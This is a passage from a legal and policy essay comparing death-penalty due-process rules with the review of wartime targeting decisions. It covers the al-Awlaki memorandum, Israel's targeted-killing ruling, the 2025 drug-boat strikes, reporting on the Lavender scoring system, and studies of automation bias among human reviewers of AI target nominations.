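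To verify the conscript as a target, an attacker only has to see that he is in uniform and isn't surrendering. The sleeping fighter needs more care, because the man in the bed could be his brother, or he could have left the group. Under the Red Cross guidance of 2009, a member who has lastingly given up his combat function is a civilian again. If he quit six months ago because the killing sickened him, a sentencing jury might treat his change of heart as a reason for mercy. An attacker must also take account of his departure, but only because it ended his membership. His remorse would not protect him if he had stayed.

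These duties matter most to a man identified as a fighter from data, because the case for targeting him depends on whether that inference is right. If his job explains the phone calls that made him look like a fighter, an attacker who could feasibly have found that out should have done so.

These rules therefore require attention to a person but not an individualized determination in the sense of *Woodson*. An officer who has made certain that the sleeping man is an active fighter has met the duty to verify. If he then learns that the man joined at gunpoint and has three small children, the duty gives him no reason to reconsider.

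### Capture instead of killing

There is a long dispute over whether soldiers may shoot a sleeping enemy fighter when they could walk into his house and arrest him without danger to anyone. This is the closest the law of war comes to a question about sparing a lawful target.

No treaty rule expressly requires capture. The Red Cross guidance therefore relies on the general principles of military necessity and humanity, and concludes that attackers should use no more force than they need, even against a lawful target. Its example is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and passes targeting information to an air force by telephone. If the other side firmly controls the area, it may be able to arrest him safely. The Pentagon lawyer Hays Parks rejected this part of the guidance in an article titled *No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect*. Shany and Shereshevsky report that key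 states and commentators largely rejected it too.

Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, defended a narrower duty in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013). He argued that the law already forbids killing an enemy soldier when it is plainly unnecessary, as when the soldier is defenceless and can be captured at no extra risk to his enemies. He relied partly on the treaty negotiations of the 1970s and on the Red Cross lawyer Jean Pictet's maxim that an army should not wound a soldier it can capture, or kill one it can wound. Schmitt replied the same year, in *Wound, Capture, or Kill*, that the law contains no such duty, express or implied. In his view, an army may generally attack enemy fighters unless they have surrendered, been captured or been put out of action by injury.

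Schmitt probably has the stronger argument about existing law. A general duty to capture would be a major restriction on warfare, and if states had accepted one, they would probably have written it down or at least welcomed the guidance. Goodman's position is more attractive morally. If the only justification for killing a soldier is that he is dangerous, it is hard to justify killing one whom a guard could lead away.

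Even Goodman's duty to capture when feasible would not protect the conscript in the column, because nobody can arrest him. It might save the sleeping fighter, but only if troops are close by. If the nearest soldiers are 100 kilometres away and a drone is overhead, capture isn't feasible and the duty doesn't apply. His life would therefore depend more on where his enemies are than on anything about him. An army could also escape the duty by fighting from a distance, even though a machine has no life to protect. Brehm observes that in policing, one of the main justifications for deadly force is missing when no officers are at risk.

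Capture also gives a man identified from data the chance to explain his telephone calls, and his captors can release him if they believe him.

Like the capital rule, the duty to capture would require someone to consider the particular person after establishing that he belongs to a category whose members may be killed. But the relevant facts would be whether he is armed, alone and within reach. His childhood, motives and record would matter only if they helped predict whether he would resist.

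### Whether human-rights law carries the rule into war

The UN Human Rights Committee found that Eversley Thompson's automatic death sentence violated the prohibition on arbitrary deprivation of life. If that prohibition also governed killing in battle, a fighter might be able to claim a right to individual consideration regardless of the law of war.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, dealt with this possibility in 1996, when the UN General Assembly asked it whether using nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. Some states argued that their use would violate the right to life. Others answered that the treaty containing that right was meant for peacetime. The court held that the right to life continues in war, but that the law of war determines what counts as an "arbitrary" killing in hostilities, because it is the *lex specialis*, the more specific law designed for that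 situation.

The law of war allows an army to kill an enemy conscript because of his status, so killing him is not normally arbitrary, even if nobody considers him individually. The reasoning in Thompson's case therefore does not apply directly to the battlefield. Heyns accepts that the law of war determines whether a killing in hostilities is arbitrary. The Committee likewise says in General Comment 36 that lethal force consistent with the law of war is in general not arbitrary.

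Outside combat, Brehm argues, human-rights law imposes a duty to "individuate" force, meaning that officials must justify it in the concrete circumstances of each case. One of the border cases she draws on concerns East Germany, which lined its frontier with mines and automatic firing devices and ordered its guards to protect it at all costs. The European Court of Human Rights found that this flagrantly violated fundamental rights, and objected to both the automatic weapons and the categorical orders.

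In Cyprus, a border guard crossed the ceasefire line to greet his Turkish counterpart. Brehm concludes from this case and a related one that the authorities must still ask whether deadly force is absolutely necessary when someone ignores a warning, may be armed or is wearing an enemy uniform. In battle, by contrast, the uniform would be enough to justify an attack.

A conscript who can be lawfully targeted by category becomes entitled to individual consideration once he is captured, even while the war continues. Brehm imagines an autonomous weapon that guards a prisoner-of-war camp and fires at anyone who tries to escape. She considers it unlawful under both bodies of law, and cites an authoritative commentary on the Geneva Conventions which says that guards may not open fire automatically even when a prisoner crosses a marked "death line". Capture therefore brings the conscript's position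 closer to that of Woodson, who was also in custody when the state decided to kill him.

It is harder to say which law governs the sleeping fighter. Shany and Shereshevsky note that human-rights law becomes more relevant the farther a situation is from the battlefield, and that lawyers often disagree about which law dominates in occupied territory or in operations against terrorists. There is a strong case for treating him as a suspect to arrest if he is sleeping in a town that the attacker's own police control, but hardly any if the town is behind enemy lines. Before targeting the man identified from data, a government has to establish that it is in an armed conflict with his group. If it isn't, membership alone cannot justify killing him, however accurate the inference.

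### What follows from silence

Shany and Shereshevsky propose a way around the 1996 ruling. The law of war takes priority where it has a specific rule, but it has few rules on some subjects, such as privacy and the protection of personal data, and scholars apply human-rights law to those even during military operations. It also has no definite rule on whether a human being must control the decision to kill. They therefore argue that the two bodies of law do not conflict on this point, and that human-rights law may be the more specific of the two. They find support for requiring human control in General Comment 36, which warns that autonomous weapons lacking "human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life.

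They acknowledge weaknesses in this argument. General Comment 36 raises questions without answering them. States may not accept the conclusion, and courts and other bodies have almost never applied human-rights law to targeting decisions in combat. The right to life can also be weighed against competing considerations, so an autonomous weapon that obeyed the law of war much better than soldiers do might still be justified.

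Where the law of war has no rule, human-rights law does not obviously fill the gap, since the International Court also said in 1996 that a weapon needs no specific authorization to be lawful. The law of war does have a rule about whom an army may kill, which permits attacks on fighters because they are fighters. So human-rights law could at most add a rule about who or what makes the decision, and could not require the decision-maker to look beyond the target's status.

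Supporters of human control often appeal to dignity. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1972 that whatever we do to another person intentionally must be aimed at him as a subject, and Robert Sparrow has used the idea against autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller reply that conventions help determine what counts as disrespect, and that people have grown used to artillery and will probably grow used to robots. Familiarity is a weak defence, because automatic death sentences were familiar to every American state in 1791, and that did not settle whether they treated prisoners with respect. A better reply is that Nagel's principle does not specify how much an attacker must know about someone to treat him as a subject. The principle rules out most of warfare if it requires knowledge of his life, but allows attack by status if recognizing him as an enemy soldier is enough.

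Shany and Shereshevsky also limit their argument to autonomous weapons. They do not think it extends directly to software that recommends targets, as long as a person remains free to reject the recommendation. So even if states accepted their reading of human-rights law, the sleeping fighter would be entitled only to have a human decide whether to kill him, and that person could lawfully decide based on the fighter's status alone.

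## How much process a planned wartime killing can carry

The law of war requires an attacker to check that a person is a fighter, but it does not prescribe a procedure. When American officials planned to kill a US citizen in Yemen, their lawyers used a constitutional test that the Supreme Court had devised for a dispute about disability benefits.

### The balancing test

In 1972 a state agency wrote to George Eldridge that he no longer seemed to be disabled, based on his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctor and a medical consultant. Eldridge wrote back to dispute one point about his condition. The agency stopped his disability payments anyway, and he sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first.

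He lost in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided about four months before *Woodson*. The Court held that the process the government owes someone depends on three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguards

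Disability payments did not depend on financial need, so losing them for a while was less serious than losing welfare. The agency could usually settle the medical question from doctors' written reports. Hearings for everyone who asked would have been expensive. Eldridge could also have a hearing later and, if the agency was wrong, collect the missing payments.

Yaser Hamdi had more to lose, because the military was holding him, an American citizen, without charge on the allegation that he had fought for the Taliban in Afghanistan. The government offered a written declaration from an official as its evidence and argued that a court should accept it without hearing from Hamdi. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor applied the *Mathews* factors in the lead opinion. She concluded that the government had to tell Hamdi the factual basis for calling him an enemy combatant and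 give him a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker.

O'Connor made large allowances for war. The government could use hearsay, and the tribunal could presume that the government's evidence was correct as long as Hamdi had a chance to rebut it. She wanted a procedure that would let "the errant tourist, embedded journalist, or local aid worker" show that the army had made a mistake. She did not require this process at the time of capture on the battlefield. Both sides agreed that the government owed it to Hamdi only once it decided to keep holding him.

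In a dissent that *Targeted Killing and Credibility Signaling* quotes, Justice Clarence Thomas recalled a 2002 CIA drone strike on a vehicle in Yemen whose passengers included an American. He wrote that O'Connor's version of due process would seem to require notice and a chance to respond in that case too, which he thought was absurd.

Even if *Mathews* applies to killing, it does not require what *Woodson* required, which was individual consideration of whether to spare someone eligible for death. O'Connor, quoting an earlier case, explained that procedural due process protects people from a "mistaken or unjustified deprivation", not from the deprivation itself. In a capital trial, that corresponds to deciding whether the defendant is eligible for the death penalty. A procedure could therefore fully satisfy *Mathews* without anyone asking whether to spare a man who really is an enemy fighter.

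### The al-Awlaki memorandum

Anwar al-Awlaki was an American preacher who, according to US officials, had become a leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. In a July 2010 memorandum, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the CIA and the military could lawfully kill him. They accepted that the Constitution probably protected him abroad, and used *Mathews*, as *Hamdi* had applied it, to decide what process he was owed. They found it sufficient that he posed a "continued and imminent" threat, that the most senior intelligence officials had reviewed the facts, that capture was infeasible, and that the agencies would keep checking whether it became feasible. A drone strike killed him on September 30, 2011.

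A later white paper, the Department of Justice's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), states the reasoning more generally. The target had to be a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or an allied force. An informed, high-level official had to decide that he posed an imminent threat, capture had to be infeasible, and the attack had to comply with the law of war. Once these conditions were met, the Constitution required no further process. The lawyers read "imminent" loosely, so the official did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future.

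Critics objected that officials were only checking their own work. *Bouncing the Executive's Blank Check* (2013) complains that the executive branch makes the whole decision itself, under procedures the government has been reluctant to disclose. The American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that the white paper starts from the premise that the target is a senior al-Qaeda leader, and compared this to assuming that a defendant is guilty and then asking whether a trial would be useful.

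*OLC Memo* (2014), a critique on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, found that the 2010 memorandum quoted the parts of *Mathews* about the private interest and the government's interest but left out the sentence about the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards. The memorandum's published text, which has many redactions, also barely describes the existing procedure. Without that description, it is difficult to see how anyone could have judged whether a better procedure was worth the added burden.

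Attorney General Eric Holder defended the policy in a speech to law students, reported by the ABA Journal, by arguing that the Constitution guarantees due process but not judicial process. He was right that *Mathews* does not always require a judge. But Eldridge received the agency's reasons and could reply to them, and Hamdi was entitled to a neutral decision-maker. Nobody independent of the government tested the case against al-Awlaki, although he had been on a target list for a year or more, which left plenty of time to do so.

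He did have a kind of notice. The law professor Deborah Pearlstein notes in *Enhancing Due Process in Targeted Killing* (2013) that officials had publicly named him as a wanted man. During a lawsuit over his reported place on the list, the government also said it would not use lethal force against him if he came forward peacefully. This gave him a chance to surrender, but it would have been of little use to someone who wanted to dispute the evidence without going to prison first.

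The legal argument is also narrow because it depended on al-Awlaki's citizenship. Pearlstein notes that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution protects foreigners whom the United States targets abroad, and most machine-nominated targets would be foreigners. For them, *Mathews* is more useful as a way to decide which checks are worth having than as a source of rights.

### Israel's four conditions

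The Supreme Court of Israel had to judge the whole policy under which Israeli forces carried out planned killings of suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza during the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. By the end of 2005, these operations had killed almost 300 members of armed groups and about 150 people near them, according to the petitioners' figures, which Judges Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch include in their decision.

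In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel*, decided in December 2006, the court refused either to ban the policy or to approve it in general. It classed the militants as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, set four conditions for attacking such a person:

- The army must have well-based and thoroughly verified information about who he is and what he does. The burden of proof on the army is heavy.
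- It may not kill him if it can use a less harmful means. Arrest and trial come first, unless they are impossible or too dangerous for the soldiers.
- Afterwards, an independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the right person and how it carried out the attack. In appropriate cases the state should compensate innocent victims.
- The expected harm to innocent people nearby must be proportionate to the military advantage.

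The verification condition requires the army to know something about the man's history. Someone who took part in fighting once and then stopped is protected again, and the army may not kill him for what he did. But someone who has made an armed group his "home" does not regain protection by resting between attacks. A classifier that finds a match with last year's behaviour cannot by itself tell these two men apart.

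Barak's conditions go further than the American ones. The lawyers who approved al-Awlaki's killing cited the same paragraph of the Israeli judgment for the point that arrest is sometimes impossible or too risky. That paragraph also requires an independent investigation, which the white paper's three conditions do not. But Barak based the preference for arrest on Israeli domestic law, and thought arrest most practical in territory the army already controlled. The preference would be hard to apply on an ordinary front line.

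### How certain an attacker must be

American military instructions in force in 2013 required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, according to Pearlstein. In May of that year the Obama administration announced a stricter policy for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It required near certainty that the terrorist target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians.

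Pearlstein distinguishes two ways of misidentifying a man called John Smith. The government may be wrong that Smith is a lawful target, or it may be right about Smith and hit somebody else. Near certainty that the target is "present" most directly addresses the second mistake. If the man who delivers cooking gas is on the list by mistake, a drone crew could be almost sure that he is the one driving a van and still kill someone who had never joined the group.

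Donald Trump replaced the policy in 2017, and Joe Biden brought back a near-certainty standard in 2022. In early 2025 CBS News reported that Trump had relaxed the limits again, giving commanders more freedom to order strikes and letting them target a wider range of people. No full text of those rules appears to be public, so it is unclear how certain an attacker outside a recognized battlefield had to be in 2026. The requirement in *Woodson* has lasted for fifty years because only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment can remove it, whereas a president can withdraw a targeting policy quickly and in secret.

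### The drug boats

On September 2, 2025, American forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people, whom Trump described as traffickers from a Venezuelan gang. By the end of the year, similar strikes there and in the eastern Pacific had killed more than 100 people, and the strikes continued in 2026. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the people on the boats were "unlawful combatants". It argued that the drugs kill Americans and that intercepting boats had failed to stop the trade. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, answered that drug trafficking is a matter for law enforcement and called for the strikes to stop.

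Which body of law applies matters far more than procedure. Outside armed conflict, police may kill only to protect life, and vetting a boat's crew carefully cannot make it lawful to blow them up. Philip Alston, who investigated unlawful killings for the UN before Heyns, wrote in 2010 that targeted killing by drone outside armed conflict was "almost never likely to be legal". His report is reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

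The administration's theory is weak. The department's own white paper quotes a common test for this kind of armed conflict: "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups". Shipping cocaine is a serious crime, but it isn't armed violence against the United States. Even in a real armed conflict, many of the crews might not be lawful targets. The Israeli court held that a civilian who gives an armed group money or general logistical help takes only an indirect part in the fighting, and that the army may not attack him for it.

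The strikes would also do badly under *Mathews*. The Coast Guard had long stopped such boats, searched them and arrested their crews, so a procedure that would expose most mistakes already existed. A courier convicted in Miami of carrying the same cocaine would go to prison. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, said after a briefing in October 2025 that officials did not think they had to identify the individuals on a boat before attacking it. That month, the United States sent two survivors of a strike on a semi-submersible home to Colombia and Ecuador instead of putting them on trial. Ecuador released its citizen because it had no evidence that he had committed a crime there.

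### A target with days and a target with minutes

In an ordinary war, where the law of war clearly applies, the *Mathews* factors can help decide how much checking a machine's nomination needs. Suppose a classifier nominates 100 people as fighters, 10 of them wrongly, and the staff have five days. They could add a search for contrary evidence that takes two hours per name. The search would catch six of the 10 mistakes but would also wrongly clear five of the 90 real fighters.

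The private interest is a life, and a killing cannot be undone. With 200 hours of work, the army would avoid killing six people it had no right to attack. It would also leave five fighters free, and they might kill someone before the army found better evidence against them. That risk is real, but the search is clearly worth making when the army has days to do it. The government also has an interest in accuracy. Pearlstein quotes an Army manual's warning that killing five insurgents is counterproductive if the collateral damage leads to the recruitment of fifty more.

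Suppose a better classifier gets only one name in 100 wrong. The same search would save fewer than one innocent person on average, and would still clear five or six fighters. *Mathews* therefore allows less process as the software improves, but the right to individual consideration in *Woodson* does not shrink with the error rate.

This calculation requires an error rate, and armies often don't know theirs. According to a small set of interviews about Iraq and Afghanistan cited by Pearlstein, 70% of collateral-damage incidents came from mistaken identification, 22% from weapon malfunctions and 8% from a deliberate decision to accept the harm. A longer review of the file would not prevent weapon malfunctions, and these rough figures suggest that most of the effort should go into checking identity.

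If the staff have four minutes, the life at stake is worth just as much and the risk of error is probably higher, but there is time for only a few safeguards. A second analyst might check the video for signs of surrender, and the officer might record one sentence of reasons. Most of the protection has to come from earlier limits on where the staff may use the software and how high a score they require, or from a later investigation.

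It matters why there are only four minutes. If a man is setting up a rocket launcher, people may die if the army waits, and his conduct is itself strong evidence that he is a fighter. If he is about to drive away and will be hard to find again, the army loses an opportunity by waiting. Then the army may have little evidence except the score, and hurrying doesn't make that score more reliable. The army also can't plead urgency if the software flagged him three weeks ago and nobody used the time. As *OLC Memo* argues about al-Awlaki, a decision to put a man on a list can be deliberate even if the final opportunity to strike him is brief.

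### Safeguards that could change a decision

Written reasons are the easiest addition. An officer who has to write down which facts connect this man to the armed group may notice that he has only a score and an address. They also give a later investigator something to test. But software can draft a plausible paragraph for every nomination, and an officer who signs 50 of them has added very little. Written reasons would work better if the officer had to name the strongest fact against the strike and explain why it did not change his mind. Approvals should need reasons at least as much as refusals do.

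Pearlstein proposes an opposition advocate, a military professional whose job is to argue against the proposed attack. The advocate could look for the neighbour who can explain the gas man's visits. However, she would have no client to interview, and her promotion might depend on the commander whose plans she opposed. She should at least report to someone outside that command.

Scale is a bigger problem. At two hours per name, 1,000 nominations a day would need 250 advocates working eight-hour shifts, which would offset much of the labour the software saved. An army could reserve advocates for planned attacks on people whose status depends on inference, since a soldier in uniform on a battlefield doesn't need one.

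Searching for contrary evidence is probably the best use of scarce time, because the search can be brief and focus on the most likely mistake. For the gas man, an analyst would ask what innocent job could explain the same calls and journeys. Language models could do some of this searching with very little time or money, but only among facts that someone has already collected. Sometimes it is more useful to ask a local source or watch the man for another day.

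Review after a strike cannot help the man who was killed, whereas Eldridge could still have had a hearing after his payments stopped. It can bring the man's family compensation and protect the next person with a similar pattern of calls. It is also the only way to learn how often nominations are wrong in practice, which is needed for the *Mathews* calculation. Pearlstein thinks the Constitution requires a hearing after the attack when there was no time for adequate process before it. The Israeli condition that the investigation be independent matters because a unit that misidentified someone from the air may repeat the mistake when it assesses the damage from the air.

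### Speed and secrecy

In *Hamdi* the government argued that officers fighting a war should not have to defend themselves in litigation half a world away, and that hearings could expose military secrets. O'Connor replied that the military already kept records on the people it detained, so summarizing those records for a tribunal would be a small burden. Her answer works less well before an attack because a fighter, unlike a detainee, may move or kill someone while officials check his file.

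Even so, the speed objection is much weaker for planned attacks than for sudden ones. When there is time, American doctrine already provides for files, lawyers and several rounds of approval. Someone who opposes one more check on grounds of speed has to show that this particular check would cause a harmful delay.

The need for secrecy is a good reason not to warn a target personally, because he would hide. Pearlstein suggests publishing the names of the groups the country considers itself at war with, which would warn people without revealing who is on a target list. An advocate with a security clearance can read secret intelligence, and an investigator can publish findings without naming informants. The Obama administration announced a standard of certainty, which shows that secrecy does not justify withholding one.

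### When procedure makes killing easier

The law professors Carol and Jordan Steiker have argued since the 1990s that the Supreme Court's regulation of the death penalty did more to legitimate it than to improve it. Outcomes remained arbitrary, but the rules were complicated enough to look demanding. Jurors could assume that judges would correct their mistakes, and the public could assume that only the worst murderers were executed.

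In *The Illusion of Heightened Standards in Capital Cases* (2023), Anna VanCleave finds support for this worry in court decisions. Courts repeatedly declare that death sentences need extra reliability, she writes, and then apply the same tests they use in other criminal cases. Some have cited that need as a reason to give prosecutors more leeway. When the federal government carried out 13 executions in 2020 and 2021, it defended them by stressing how many courts had reviewed the cases. VanCleave argues that talk of higher standards usually adds no real protection, though she does not claim that capital defendants are generally worse off than other defendants.

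The same could easily happen in targeting. A file with a score, a lawyer's note, a paragraph of reasons and three signatures looks more careful than a file with a score alone, even if everyone who signed relied on the score. The assurance that the highest intelligence officials had reviewed the case against al-Awlaki offered similar comfort, because it described the reviewers' rank and not what they had done to test the evidence.

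The Steikers' warning has less force on an ordinary battlefield. A state can abolish the death penalty, so procedures that make it respectable may prolong its use. An army under attack will keep killing enemy fighters whether or not it has an opposition advocate, so a check that catches some mistakes is a gain even if it also makes the officers feel better. The warning is much stronger for killings a government could simply stop, such as the boat strikes, where an elaborate review of each crew might make an unlawful policy look lawful.

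An army can find out whether a safeguard has any effect by counting how many nominations it stops and how often later investigation shows that approved nominations were wrong. It needs both figures, since a low number of refusals could mean that the nominations are excellent or that nobody is checking them. It should publish both because the officials who designed the procedure have an interest in believing that it works.

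## Whether approving a machine's nominee counts as considering the person

A reviewer with full power to refuse a nomination may never use it because he thinks someone else has really made the decision. An American death-penalty case dealt with this problem among jurors.

### Jurors who thought the decision lay elsewhere

Bobby Caldwell shot and killed the owner of a small grocery store in Mississippi while robbing it. At the sentencing hearing, his lawyers described his youth, his poverty and his family, and told the jurors that his life was in their hands. The prosecutor called this unfair. He told the jurors, "Your job is reviewable," because the state's supreme court would automatically review a death sentence. When the defence objected, the judge sided with the prosecutor. The jury chose death. The state's supreme court then split four to four on whether to uphold the sentence, which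 left it in place.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), five justices to three set the sentence aside. They held that a death sentence cannot stand if the state has led the jurors to believe that responsibility for it rests with someone else. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion explains why such a belief makes death more likely:

- An appeal court reads a written record, never meets the defendant and usually presumes that the jury was right. If the jurors leave the decision to the judges and the judges defer to the jurors, a man can die without anyone having decided that he should.
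- Jurors who doubt that death is right may still vote for it to express their disgust at the crime, expecting the judges to correct them.
- Only death sentences go to automatic review, so a juror who wants to pass the decision on can do so only by voting for death.
- Choosing whether someone dies is so unpleasant that people readily believe a more qualified person will do it.

Much of this applies to targeting. An analyst may forward a doubtful name because an officer still has to approve it, and the officer may then approve it because the analyst forwarded it. A refused name usually is not reviewed further, while an approved one goes to a lawyer and to the staff who estimate civilian harm. So an officer who is unsure and wants someone else to review the name usually has to approve it.

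Caldwell's jurors, though, relied on judges who would act after them, whereas an officer relies on software that has already produced its answer. *Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994) is closer, since the jurors had learned that another jury had already sentenced the defendant to death for a different murder. The Court upheld their sentence, five to four, because the information had not misled them about their own role. By analogy, an army may tell an officer that a man has a high score, but not that the score is decisive.

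### A reviewer in front of a list

Asaro's reviewer, who approves a stream of targets on a screen, may know that the decision is his but lacks both the time and the information to make it. The jurors in Caldwell had both but were misinformed about their role. Either problem can result in nobody considering the person.

Asaro thinks we should blame such a reviewer less for his mistakes, and that the people who designed a system likely to put him in that position have acted irresponsibly. He also argues that we may excuse exhausted people who make bad decisions when they have only seconds, but should not make their performance the standard for machines. He therefore rejects the defence of automation that machines already do as well as people in those conditions.

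Devitt (2022), who studies human responsibility in military systems, calls people in this position "cooked apples", to distinguish them from the "bad apples" whom armies tend to blame for atrocities. She argues that an operator is morally to blame only if he understood the situation, was able to intervene and had real control over his decision. By this standard, an operator who cannot critically examine the software's output is not to blame, even if the official procedure gives him the final say. Devitt expects the public to punish him anyway after a disaster, while those who built and maintained the system face little accountability.

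### What Israeli officers described

The most detailed account of reviewers like those Asaro describes is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), about the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza. It relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. They said that in earlier wars the army had targeted only senior commanders in their homes, and approving each attack had required a long process of cross-checking. After October 7, the army extended these attacks to every member of Hamas's military wing, and analysts could not keep up.

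Lavender learned the characteristics of known members and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that 90% belonged to Hamas. About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, the army approved general use of the list. From then on, officers were to treat a nomination essentially as an order and did not have to look at the intelligence behind it.

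One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He did dozens of these checks a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Someone still had to consider the expected civilian deaths before each bombing.

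That check could not catch the mistake B. described as the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The new user would pass the check because his voice was also male.

The 90% figure does not establish that exactly 3,700 of the 37,000 were errors. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, and a sample drawn at one threshold is weak evidence of the error rate among names added at a lower one. Another source said the developers had trained the model on some civil defence workers as if they were Hamas operatives, which would have made it more likely to flag people with similar jobs.

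The IDF, Israel's army, rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

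The denial of any predictive system is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, and added that people make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

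The dispute about human checking is harder to settle because the army describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be telling the truth. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that the tools seem to have served speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems.

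Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2024 investigation by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin and conclude that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. This makes it less plausible that the software forced the pace and puts more of the responsibility on the commanders, but it does not show that B. looked any longer than he said.

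The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, but others said the army approved general use of the list about two weeks into the war. So it is unclear how many people the army killed under the loosest version of the procedure.

### American practice

Less is public about how American officers review nominations. Kahn and colleagues cite Katrina Manson's reporting that the US command responsible for the 2026 war against Iran used Maven extensively, and that information which once took hours or days to reach senior commanders now took minutes. Faster delivery need not shorten the review and could even leave more time for it.

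American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of that war, an average of one every 86 seconds. If 100 officers had shared the review evenly over those 24 hours, each would have had more than two hours per target, while five officers would have had about seven minutes. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand, and most were probably sites and equipment, not individual people. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many people reviewed the nominations or how many they refused, so we cannot tell from the total whether the review was careful.

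The Pentagon's rules for buying such software also have a gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) traces a hypothetical targeting program through those rules. The program's manager would have to follow the department's policies on responsible AI, but the rules contain no fixed step, before the program leaves its planning phase, for checking that people can meaningfully oversee the system. A conscientious manager could still run that check, and the study does not claim that any real program skipped it.

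### Experiments on deference

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested for it in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw a rapid series of eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

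The robot warned participants that it could make mistakes. In fact, its advice was random, and it disagreed with them half the time, whatever the right answer was.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
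| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer and became about 16% more confident in it, although the robot's agreement was uninformative. An officer who checks a name and agrees with the software may also become more confident without learning anything about the person named.

These results show that a confident-looking adviser can easily sway people who are unsure, but they do not measure how people behave in a targeting cell. The task was a memory puzzle, and participants could not look at the image again or seek other evidence. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, so it made sense to follow a partner they thought was better, but they were wrong to assume it was better without evidence. There was also no human adviser for comparison, so some of the effect may come from receiving advice of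 any kind.

The stakes did have some influence. Participants who initially identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who initially identified enemies. This is mildly reassuring, because software that nominates targets always suggests enemies, the answer participants were more reluctant to switch to. But everyone in the experiment had to commit to an answer before hearing the robot's, whereas an officer who starts with a list of nominees may never form a view of his own.

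Kahn and colleagues tested people much closer to the job. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education and had done the same task earlier. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

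Military education may explain the difference, although the researchers say they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered. They received a tiny amount of course credit for a survey that typically took 12 minutes, and they had no superior demanding more targets.

Motivation seems to strongly affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something like their real work found much weaker bias, or none. These results should encourage armies that train their reviewers well. But B. described constant pressure to produce more targets, and an officer under that pressure has little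 more reason to look for mistakes than someone paid by the task.

People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but under extreme stress, the crew rejected that identification. Shany and Shereshevsky cite an experiment in which national-security experts were less willing to start military action when AI had done the intelligence analysis than when people had. They also warn that commanders may rely too much on human intelligence officers.

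How much human reviewers defer to the machine depends on their training, their workload and what their superiors reward. An army can change all three, so reviewers will not inevitably approve the machine's nominees without scrutiny.

### Jurors who decided early

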